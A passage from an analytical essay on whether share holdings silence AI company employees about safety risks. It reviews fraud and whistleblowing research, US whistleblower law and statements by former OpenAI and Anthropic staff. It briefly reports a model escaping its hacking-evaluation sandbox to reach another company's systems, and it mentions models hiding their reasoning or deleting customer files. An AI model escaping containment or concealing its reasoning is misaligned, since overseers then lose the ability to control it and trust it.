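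Owning and trading the assets moved people's votes towards parties that were more supportive of the peace process. The participants had become more aware of the economic risks of conflict and less opposed to making concessions for peace. Jha and Shayo conclude that they were not voting to raise the value of their shares, since one person's vote has almost no effect on a share price, and someone who has already sold gains nothing from the result.

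People who held Palestinian assets were more likely to connect their shares' performance with peace, but they were less interested in trading, and Israeli shares did better during the study. The two kinds of asset had about the same effect on votes. A person's views may therefore depend less on exactly which shares she owns than on what she learns from following them.

For AI staff, this could work in either direction. Someone who closely follows an AI developer's share price may come to see a slowdown mainly as a loss. An employee with savings spread across the whole economy would have more reason to think about what a disaster would do to the rest of it. If Jha and Shayo's explanation also applies to AI staff, owning shares could change their opinion of a slowdown even if they never thought about protecting the shares' value. But the trial lasted weeks and participants received their assets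 as a gift, while AI staff hold theirs for years and chose the company that issued them.

### A similar test for AI staff

To repeat the housing study with AI staff, a researcher would need a private choice that reveals what they expect. Such a choice is harder to find for AI than for house prices, because no investment pays out after human extinction. Someone who expects a catastrophe by 2030 has little reason to save for a pension, but neither does someone who expects AI to make everybody rich by then. Whether an employee buys or sells company shares is better evidence of whether she expects a slowdown than of whether she thinks one is needed. Some of Anthropic's staff kept shares they could have sold in early 2026, which could reflect loyalty or hopes of a higher price as easily as confidence in the company's safety.

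Private forecasts are more promising. An organisation outside the company could ask staff to estimate the chances of events that will be settled within a year, such as whether outside evaluators will find that the next model hides its reasoning, or whether the company will release a model before finishing a test its own policy requires. It would pay for accuracy, as Google did, but keep individual answers from the employer so that nobody could use them to impress a manager. It would also ask a random sample of staff to answer the same questions publicly, under their own names.

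If staff put the chance of such events at 30% in private and 10% in public, they would be withholding or at least softening a concern. If they answered 10% in both cases and the events then happened 30% of the time, they would have honestly misjudged the risk. Shares would be the more likely cause if the gap or the error grew with the size of a person's unsold stake. The researchers could also repeat the survey as each stage of Anthropic's lock-up ended, to see whether the public answers became more candid.

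Academic researchers with the same technical knowledge and no equity could serve as a comparison group here too by answering the same questions, although they would know less about the company's models. Google DeepMind staff could be another comparison group, since they have inside knowledge of similar systems and a stake that depends less on AI. If Anthropic's staff forecast their own models' failures no better than outsiders did, they would resemble the mortgage managers, whose extra knowledge did not help them with their own homes.

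The message in Anthropic's staff group chat after Coxon resigned is rough evidence for the private half of this test. It implied that staff were more worried in private than in public, which fits withholding concerns better than sincere optimism. But one message can't show how many colleagues agreed, how worried they were or whether money had kept them quiet.

A proper test would need the company's cooperation or many volunteers, and volunteers might be unusually worried or unusually loyal. Serious incidents are rare, so measuring anyone's accuracy would take dozens of questions. A listed company might object that the answers were inside information, which was one of the problems Google faced in choosing topics for its internal prediction markets. For questions about extinction, researchers could compare private answers with public ones but could never check which were right.

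## Company records on share options, rewards and whistleblowing

Court records and company filings show which employees reported wrongdoing and how much equity their companies gave staff. Economists have used these records to study whether options keep ordinary employees quiet and whether rewards lead them to report wrongdoing. The wrongdoing in these records is nearly always fraud, which differs in important ways from the dangers that worry AI staff.

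### Options at companies that misreported their profits

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, came closest to testing the claim about AI staff. They studied American companies whose shareholders had sued them for publishing misleading accounts. Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016) reports a sample of 784 cases at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, covering 1,243 years of misreporting.

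Companies that misreport usually overstate their profits, which pushes up the share price. An employee with options therefore gains for as long as nobody exposes the misreporting. Call and colleagues measured the options that companies granted to rank-and-file staff, meaning employees below the top executives, as a percentage of all the company's shares. The legal writer Cydney Posner reported these averages:

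| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of the company |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, from its start until its discovery | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after its discovery | 1.67% |
| Control companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies where no employee blew the whistle | 2.44% |
| Misreporting companies where an employee did | 1.37% |

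Call and colleagues compared the misreporting companies' option grants with those of control companies and with the same companies' grants in other years. The first comparison accounts for anything that affected American business in general, such as the popularity of options during the dot-com boom. The second accounts for a company's lasting habits, which seem to explain most of the gap between the two groups. If the control companies' grants were steady, the misreporting companies already granted 0.55 percentage points more than them before misreporting, and only another 0.32 points more while misreporting.

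That increase is evidence about managers. One of the three researchers told the Wall Street Journal that "companies compensate you for not speaking up". AI developers presumably grant equity to attract and keep people, but it could make those people quieter even if nobody meant to buy their silence. The comparison between companies with and without a whistleblower is more relevant to AI staff.

Companies where nobody spoke up granted 78% more options than companies where somebody did. Their staff also held more options in total, 6.14% of the company's shares against 3.47%. This pattern is consistent with options discouraging whistleblowing, but company size could also produce it. Large companies have more employees who might report something, and they attract more attention from journalists and regulators. They may also give staff a smaller percentage of their shares in options, because each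 percentage point is worth more. They could therefore have lower option percentages and more whistleblowers even if options had no effect. The 78% figure is a ratio of two simple averages, so it doesn't adjust for company size.

The figures for total holdings could also partly reflect how long the misreporting lasted. Staff build up options year by year, so they might have had less time to accumulate them if a whistleblower stopped the misreporting early. The averages for companies with and without a whistleblower are both below the 2.49% for misreporting companies as a whole. That would be impossible if they covered the same companies over the same period, so the whistleblowing and misreporting figures can't be directly compared.

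### Sloan's objections

The accounting researcher Richard Sloan discussed the study in the same issue of the journal, in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016). He called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and asked for more research into employees' motives. Call and colleagues had also described their evidence as circumstantial, because they could not observe why anyone spoke or kept quiet. *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) sets out two other explanations that Sloan gave for why options and misreporting occur together.

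One of his explanations is a shortage of cash. A company that is running out of money is tempted to make its accounts look better than they are, and it also has a reason to pay staff in options, which require no cash. The high grants before the misreporting fit this explanation. The fall in grants after discovery fits less well, because a company fighting lawsuits is probably even shorter of cash than before, though staff might by then have refused options in a company whose share price had just collapsed. A cash shortage could also explain some of the silence. Employees of a struggling company may keep quiet because they fear that exposing its accounts would bankrupt it and they would lose their jobs.

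Sloan's other explanation is that the shares were overpriced. A company that has inflated its share price can pay staff cheaply in options, because they value the options based on the inflated price. This explains why grants rose during the misreporting and fell afterwards. It is also a plausible reason for silence, since an employee who believes the share price probably doesn't suspect fraud and so has nothing to report. Her options would be a result of her optimism, as Bergman and Jenter argued that companies may choose to pay in options because their staff are already optimistic.

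Most employees' holdings are small, which is a further puzzle. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds at large American companies over roughly the same period. They found that at three-quarters of companies, the average employee held options worth $6,699 or less. An employee with $6,699 in options would lose at most that amount if a fraud came out, which seems too little to matter much beside the risk of losing her job.

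Options could still have silenced the few employees who knew about the fraud if those employees held far more than the average, as finance managers might well have. In *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality*, Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2022) studied the accounting staff who prepare companies' figures. They found that the link between the staff's incentives and the quality of the accounts was stronger at companies whose senior executives had more to gain from misreporting. Whether an employee's pay affects a company's honesty may therefore depend on the employee's job and on what senior executives stand to gain. At an AI company, the equivalent employees are the evaluators and safety researchers, who are the most likely to know about a skipped test.

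Among these companies, silence was more common where options were generous, but options may have been only a small part of the reason. The study could also underestimate their effect because it includes only companies whose misreporting became public. If options kept everyone quiet at a company and nobody else discovered the fraud, that company is missing from the data.

### Options, earnings and workplace injuries

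An employee who wants the share price to rise can do more than keep quiet. Holderness and colleagues found more earnings management, which means presenting accounts or arranging business to mislead people about a company's performance, at companies that gave their ordinary staff more options. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management*, attributes the difference to what staff did in the business, such as offering customers overly generous credit or producing more goods than the company needed. Staff did not seem to be altering accounting judgements.

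The relationship was stronger at companies with fewer employees, where each person has more influence over the result and colleagues can watch one another more easily. It was weaker where more of the directors were independent. Holderness and colleagues acknowledge that Sloan's explanations could apply to their study too. They tried to separate cause from effect with an instrumental variable, and the result held. Such a variable affects how many options a company grants but should have no other connection with its earnings management. They also caution that the extra effort options encourage could benefit a company more than the earnings management harms it.

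These results broadly support Call and colleagues, since in both studies options were associated with behaviour that protected the share price in the short term. At an AI company, the equivalent of generous credit might be a team rushing a safety evaluation so that a model can go on sale before the quarter ends. The team could do this without withholding any concerns, by spending less time looking for them.

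Options can also make a workplace safer. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, a study in Management Science, found that companies that gave ordinary staff options had lower injury rates. Its main test used an American accounting rule that made companies count options as an expense, and compared how injury rates changed around that time at companies the rule affected to different degrees. The researchers think options reduce injuries by encouraging staff to stay longer and cooperate more. The effect was larger at companies whose workers changed jobs often, and at those where workers could more easily leave the effort to others.

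Fewer recorded injuries could also mean that staff with options had stopped reporting them, which would support the claim that equity keeps employees silent. The researchers tested for this and ruled out a drop in whistleblowing about safety as the explanation. This is the best evidence in the company records that equity need not make employees hide a danger. But a worker who ignores a faulty machine may be injured by it, and the researchers found that injuries also hurt the company's performance, so staff and shareholders both benefit from fixing the machine. The closest equivalent at an AI company is an accident that would damage the company itself, such as a model deleting a customer's files. Employees with equity have much less reason to act on a danger that falls mainly on outsiders or appears years later.

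### What happened to employees who exposed frauds

Dyck and colleagues started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept only suits against large American companies and excluded those that judges had dismissed or that the companies had settled for under $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. They then read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first brought the alleged fraud to light. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board.

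Employees exposed 17% of these frauds, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 15%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, and auditors about 10%. Shareholders exposed only 3%, although the fraud was costing them money. The true figure for employees may be higher, since some journalists may have had tips from employees they did not mention.

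Economists have argued that a company's owners should be the ones to watch over it, since they have the most to lose. Dyck and colleagues found no significant support for this, and their results did not change when they counted employees of companies with generous options as owners. This is weak evidence against the argument that an owner will speak up to protect her stake, because options counted as generous if they averaged more than $6,699 per employee. The mean stake at Anthropic was over 6,000 times that amount at the listing price.

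Employees who exposed a fraud usually suffered for it. In 37% of the 27 cases that an employee exposed, the employee concealed his or her identity, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 45%. Of those who came forward by name, 82% (14 of 17 people, judging by the percentages) said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Several said they would not do it again. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed a fraud at the photocopier company Xerox, said his client would "never get a job in Corporate America again".

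These figures suggest that Lena, the invented researcher who put her risk of dismissal at 20%, was optimistic. At 82%, her expected loss of unvested equity would be $8.2 million instead of $2 million, and even a much more effective warning might not seem worth it. But some of the 14 kept their jobs with different duties, and employees who keep their jobs keep vesting. Also, 29% of the named cases involved wrongful dismissal suits, so some people may have spoken out because they had already been dismissed. On the other hand, the employees most likely to suffer for speaking out may have stayed silent, which would leave them out of the data.

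Dyck and colleagues concluded that employees who want to protect their reputation do best to change jobs as soon as possible without blowing the whistle. Someone who leaves an AI company without saying why may have reached the same conclusion. She forfeits her unvested equity by leaving, but her silence protects the value of what has vested.

Money may have been a motive in some of the named cases, and fear in others. About 35% of the employees seem to have reported the fraud to avoid legal liability for their own part in it. An AI researcher who works on a dangerous but lawful model has no such liability, and so lacks one of the most common reasons for reporting fraud.

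### Paying people to report

Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes a fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Whistleblowers can bring these cases, known as qui tam suits, themselves. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* explains that they file a sealed complaint in federal court, nearly always with a lawyer's help. A company that loses can owe three times the damages plus a fine for each false claim, so the rewards can be very large. In the three qui tam cases that had settled in Dyck and colleagues' sample, whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

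These rewards exist only where the government has lost money. Dyck and colleagues therefore compared healthcare companies, which earn much of their revenue from government programmes, with companies in other industries. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but judging by the percentages, there were only about 20 healthcare frauds, and employees exposed seven to nine of them.

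Dyck and colleagues considered three other explanations. Rewards might encourage false accusations, but the proportion of frivolous suits was lower in healthcare than elsewhere. Employees in closely regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing, but regulated industries in general had no more employee whistleblowers than others. Healthcare companies might also have fewer layers of management, which would let more staff see what executives were doing. Employees did expose fewer frauds at companies with more layers, but the healthcare effect was about the same after allowing for this. Healthcare frauds may also be easier for ordinary staff to notice, because they often involve individual bills, and these tests don't cover that possibility.

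The comparison suggests that potential whistleblowers respond to money, which makes it more plausible that money can also discourage them from speaking. But most of those in the sample spoke without any prospect of a reward, and only 29% of the named employees brought a qui tam suit. At an event where Call presented his study, a whistleblower advocate named Kohn said that nobody earning hundreds of thousands of dollars would report major corruption if it meant ending up in the "poorhouse", according to ProMarket. The cases of the named employees show that some people will take a heavy loss, but not how many others in the same position would.

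Outside these schemes, whistleblowers can earn little from reporting. Dyck and colleagues describe Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, who tried to profit from what he knew. He began betting against the company's shares but stopped when he realised this was insider trading. A short seller he talked to paid him nothing, a newspaper refused to pay, the government would not hire him, and a lawyer suing the company gave him only a small consulting job.

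The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, banned retaliation against employees who report fraud but offered them no reward. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this protection changed how often employees exposed frauds. Their data end in 2004, so they might have missed a change that took several years.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects. By 2016 the SEC had paid more than $100 million, including one award of over $30 million, according to Posner. The programme took effect in August 2011, so it barely overlaps with the period that Call and colleagues studied, and their results can't show whether a large reward would outweigh an employee's options.

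The evidence that whistleblower reports are useful is stronger than the evidence that the SEC's rewards produce more of them. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* describes research by Mr Wilde, who found that tips typically concerned companies that were significantly more likely to have misreported in the period before the whistleblower came forward. Some of the cases were inconsequential, but the finding suggests that most whistleblowers had noticed something real. It doesn't show how many would have stayed silent without the money.

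A large reward can match an AI employee's equity, but it is uncertain and slow to arrive. The three settled qui tam cases paid an average of $46.7 million, about the same as the mean stake at Anthropic at the listing price, and took between five and ten years. A smaller reward can also change a person's decision, because speaking doesn't put her whole stake at risk. About $100,000 more would have been enough for Lena to speak. A 2% chance of receiving 10% of a $100 million penalty would be worth $200,000 to her, which is more than enough. But she cannot expect such a reward, because nothing she is worried about is illegal.

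### From fraud to AI risk

Accounting fraud is illegal, and documents can usually establish what happened. Even so, nearly all of the cases Dyck and colleagues studied were settled without any admission of guilt, so "fraud" in this research means a credible allegation. AI staff often have something much less definite to report, such as a disputed forecast about lawful conduct. Someone who stays silent about it may be doing so for money, but she may also doubt that she is right. Neither Call and colleagues nor Dyck and colleagues had to deal with that possibility.

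Exposing a fraud probably lowers the share price much more than a warning about AI risk does. Dyck and colleagues found that shares fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the exposure of a fraud. Lena expected her warning to lower the share price by only 0.5% on average. A 20% fall would cost her $4 million on her $20 million stake, forty times the loss she expected from her warning. If options silenced employees because they feared a collapse in the share price, the same percentage stake should have a weaker effect on someone whose warning about AI would barely move the price. Proof that a company had concealed a failed safety test would be closer to the fraud cases.

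AI staff hold far more equity, though, which could more than make up for this. Excluding the founders' shares, Anthropic's staff hold about 15% of the company, compared with 6.14% for staff at the misreporting companies where nobody blew the whistle. The gap per person is much larger. At none of the companies in these studies did staff typically hold millions of dollars in shares, so any estimate of the effect at Anthropic goes far beyond the evidence.

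A person who thinks that AI could kill everyone also has a stronger moral reason to speak than someone who has discovered inflated profits. The fraud studies can't show how much difference that makes.

### What the law offers AI staff

American law mostly protects people who report that a company has broken the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only when government employees make them. Private-sector employees are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. State laws vary, but most also protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as an exception.

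Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model being evaluated for its hacking abilities escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body beforehand.

California's SB 53, an AI safety law passed in 2025, goes somewhat further by protecting some reports of danger as well as reports of illegal acts. But the danger must be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments also narrowed which employees the law protects.

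| Law | What an AI employee could report | What it offers her |
|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Fraud against the federal government | 15% to 30% of the money recovered |
| SEC whistleblower programme | Violations of securities law | 10% to 30% of the penalties collected |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Protection from retaliation, for some employees |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Substantial and specific dangers, security lapses, breaches of federal law | Protection from retaliation, but no reward |

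An employee can sometimes use the fraud laws to report a safety problem. Suppose Ruth, the invented researcher from earlier, learns that her company has skipped a safety test. If the company told investors that it had run the test, she may have a securities violation to report to the SEC. If it told a government customer the same thing to get paid, she may be able to bring a qui tam suit. If it made no false statements, neither law helps her, however dangerous the model is. A company that makes detailed public promises about safety may therefore give its staff more problems they can safely report.

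Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives a different example of fraud in the industry, "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. The SEC has already charged two investment advisers with this. It is far from what most safety researchers worry about.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would fill much of the gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real. The bill also covers reports to a supervisor with the authority to act, according to *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) by AIWI, an organisation that wants the bill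 strengthened. This matters because many employees at AI companies would take a concern to a manager first.

The word "specific" could still exclude some of the concerns that matter most. An employee who reports that a particular model helped testers design a pathogen describes a specific danger, but one who thinks the whole industry has a 10% chance of causing human extinction may not, even if her belief is reasonable. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for decades and that courts have not made employees wait for a catastrophe before speaking. But those cases did not involve forecasts about a technology that does not yet exist.

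The bill would help with forfeiture more than with the price effect. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, its remedies are reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for damages, and an employment contract could not waive them. Suppose Lena earns $400,000 a year and the company dismisses her for a protected report. If she wins her case after two years, she would get $1.6 million in double back pay. Her unvested equity was worth $10 million and would all have vested by then, so most of her compensation would depend on whether the court counted the lost equity as back pay or damages. If her report had lowered the share price, the bill would not cover the loss on the rest of her stake.

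The bill might also leave former employees of unlisted companies exposed. It would override agreements not to disparage an employer, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, so a company could no longer enforce the kind of promise that OpenAI once required. But a company might still exclude a critic from its next tender offer, and a court would probably have to decide whether that counted as retaliation.

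The bill was still pending in Congress in early November 2026. Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to get the original bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. A separate draft that Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* described in June would also protect AI whistleblowers, but for three years it would override state laws on the development of AI models.

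The defence bill was still under negotiation in November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. Democrats had won control of both chambers in the midterm elections, so the current Congress had only a few weeks left to agree on a text. If the AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

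## What former AI staff say about money and speaking out

Researchers who study fraud have to infer employees' motives from their actions, but some people who have left AI companies have described their own motives, and a few have mentioned their equity. Many public statements by former staff are general warnings about risk, or discuss only the companies' money. Stars and Stripes reported, for example, that signatories of the 2024 open letter wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight. An employee could agree with that without thinking about her own shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Jacob Coxon have each talked about their own equity.

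### Two researchers and OpenAI's exit agreement

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity. Pixel Envy's blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's account of these terms and Sam Altman's response. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known its exit documents threatened to.

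Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly if it built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does economically valuable work better than people. He refused to sign the agreement. A few weeks later, a LessWrong user called simeon_c asked whether donors could compensate him. In the discussion, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he had given up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and added that they were "doing fine". A later TIME profile put the equity at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family had no more than about $350,000 left.

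Kokotajlo was prepared to give up this much because, he wrote, he wanted to stay free to criticise the company later. He added that he wasn't yet sure what he would say and that media attention scared him a bit. He didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. Many people in his position would have signed, since someone with nothing particular to say when she leaves has little reason to turn down $2 million. If she becomes worried a year later, she will already have promised to keep quiet.

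The agreement also meant that former employees, who should have been freest to speak, could lose more money by doing so. Lena, the invented researcher, would expect to lose only about $50,000 if she left with $10 million in vested shares and then published her warning. Under OpenAI's terms, she could have lost all $10 million.

According to simeon_c, OpenAI gave back Kokotajlo's vested equity after Vox's reporting, so he seems to have lost nothing in the end, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. Another commenter thought donors should pay for a lawsuit instead of compensating individuals, because a court would probably reject the threat to vested equity and other former employees would then feel much safer speaking.

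Saunders, by contrast, signed the agreement to keep the right to sell his equity, TIME reported. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in February 2024, announced his departure online without giving a reason, and answered "no comment" when someone asked for one. In June, after OpenAI had told him that it didn't intend to enforce the agreement, he told TIME that the company was putting off hard questions in order to release products, and that Altman was uncomfortable with oversight. He also said that by speaking he "might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars", but that a public debate mattered more.

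Of the three cases, Saunders's is the clearest sign that equity can keep employees silent. To protect his shares, he accepted the promise, said little for about four months, and spoke once OpenAI had backed down. But OpenAI also released him from a legal promise when it backed down, so his timing can't show whether the money or the promise had kept him quiet.

His interview also shows that a small risk of losing a lot of money does not always keep people silent. Suppose, using invented figures, that his equity was worth $3 million and he saw a 5% chance that OpenAI would shut him out of future tender offers. His expected loss from giving the interview would have been $150,000, compared with up to $3 million a few months earlier. A change of that size could easily decide whether a person speaks.

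### Jacob Coxon's shares in two companies

Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic after four months. If he had stayed until his six-month cliff in early November, shortly before the company listed, he would have owned shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

In that remark, Coxon was denying that he would profit from speaking out. He did not tell Axios that equity had ever kept him quiet. A sceptic might think that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. If so, shares give an employee a reason to exaggerate the danger. Coxon had already written in his resignation post that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

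Both suspicions could be correct, because they concern different kinds of statement. A general warning that AI is becoming dangerously powerful might raise a company's value, while a report that the company skipped a test would almost certainly lower it. Shares would then make staff more willing to talk about extinction and less willing to report a specific failure. Coxon's warning was general. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he was worried about what racing would lead to.

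Coxon also still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and has not disclosed how much. At an event at Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked why he kept it if he thought the technology could threaten humanity. Coxon agreed that it was "blood money" but said that he liked money, according to NDTV. He added that he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. People on social media ridiculed him, and a few days later he committed to giving the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He has not named the organisations.

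The researcher's OpenAI shares do not seem to have softened his criticism. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his resignation post, in which he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race. He was thus harsher about the staff of the company whose shares he owned. His warnings did not visibly hurt his stake either. The Standard cited reports that investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, up from $852 billion in the spring.

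Reich suggested that keeping the shares could undermine Coxon's credibility. A LessWrong commenter who discussed cash pay for risk evaluators had argued the reverse, that a warning is more believable when it costs the speaker money. Who is right depends partly on whether listeners expect the warning to lower or raise the share price.

But speaking out costs far more if the public expects critics to give up their equity. Lena's expected loss of $50,000 after leaving assumes that she keeps her shares. If she thought she had to donate them before anyone would take her seriously, speaking out would cost her the full $10 million, as it could have under OpenAI's exit agreement. An employee who watched the reaction to Coxon might reasonably decide to wait until she had sold her shares, or never to speak.

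### Others who left

Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and said that its safety culture had taken a "backseat" to releasing products. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. In a letter quoted in The New Indian Express' *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and mentioned pressures inside organisations and across society. Money may have been one of those pressures, but the quoted passages do not mention it. Neither TIME, which reported Leike's departure, nor The New Indian Express said what happened to the two men's equity.

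| Person | Employer and date of leaving | Equity | What he said about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | OpenAI, February 2024 | Vested; signed the exit agreement to keep the right to sell | Speaking might cost him access to equity worth millions |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Gave it up by refusing to sign; OpenAI reportedly gave it back | It was worth at least 85% of his family's net worth |
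| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Not reported | Spoke of the company putting products before safety, not of his own equity |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Not reported | Spoke of pressure on values, without naming money |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Gave up unvested Anthropic equity; kept OpenAI equity, then promised to donate its value | He had nothing left to gain from Anthropic's valuation; he liked money |

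Only three of the five mentioned their own money, and each described money he had given up, put at risk or felt he had to defend keeping. None of them said he had watched a danger develop and kept quiet to protect his shares. Saunders came closest, because he had signed a promise of silence to keep his shares.

Employees who leave over safety don't always lose money. Several former employees told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion when Anthropic listed. An OpenAI employee worried about safety could follow them, receive new equity from a company with a better reputation, and never tell the public why she had moved. To outsiders, this would look like an ordinary change of jobs. Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and he warned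 the public only when he left Anthropic too.

Criticising a company where one has never worked also carries little financial risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). The remark is harsher than any the five made, but Adler had no unvested Anthropic shares to lose by making it.

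### Staff who speak while they still hold shares

Some current employees give high estimates of the danger under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in response to Coxon's post that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he thought the chance was above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people acts as its developers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. At OpenAI, the engineer Hieu Pham wrote that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing", though he then asked what people would have left to do.

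Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Most of those researchers presumably had no shares in a leading AI developer. Hubinger's estimate is slightly higher than theirs, so there's no sign that equity has made him play down the danger. But people who choose to work on AI safety, as he did, tend to be more worried to begin with.

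Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff at Anthropic probably have larger stakes, since early employees hold most of the equity. If large stakes led people to talk themselves out of their worries, one might expect senior staff to be less concerned. Hiring could explain why they are more concerned. Nolan's article on Anthropic's culture says that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and three former employees and two people familiar with the company told her that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew. Senior staff may have started out so much more worried than later recruits that they are still the most worried people in the company, even if they became somewhat less worried as they grew rich.

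Hubinger and Marks also risked less money than their words might suggest, because Anthropic itself warns investors about extinction in its prospectus. Hubinger's remark that the company had no plan for superintelligence was more specific, but investors still valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion ten weeks later. Staff could conclude that they can discuss the danger in general terms without lowering the value of their shares.

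### What Anthropic's leaders say about money

A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining Anthropic for the right reasons. Fore reported that he was also concerned about how large financial incentives would affect the company's ability to retain employees who are committed to its mission. Neither report says he feared his staff would hide safety concerns. But someone who joined mainly for the money would have less reason to risk it by raising a safety concern.

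Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would react if Anthropic one day stopped developing AI because of the danger and its shares became worthless. Other applicants remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee said the company suggests questions to interviewers but does not fully script them.

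Two other former employees told Axios that the question had not previously been part of the interview. They disputed only how long Anthropic had asked it. Posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that candidates heard it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said about two years ago that the company had held culture interviews since its first day. These accounts would be consistent if Anthropic added the question once its shares had become valuable.

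Candidates' answers probably reveal little about what they would do. One wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Some applicants pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and a coach could easily teach them a better answer. The question may even make money harder to discuss later, because an employee who got her job by saying she would accept losing her shares might be embarrassed to admit she was keeping quiet to protect them.

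In January 2026, all seven of Anthropic's founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) reported that Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion at the time. By the time the company went public, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Each founder would still have about $4 billion after giving those shares away.

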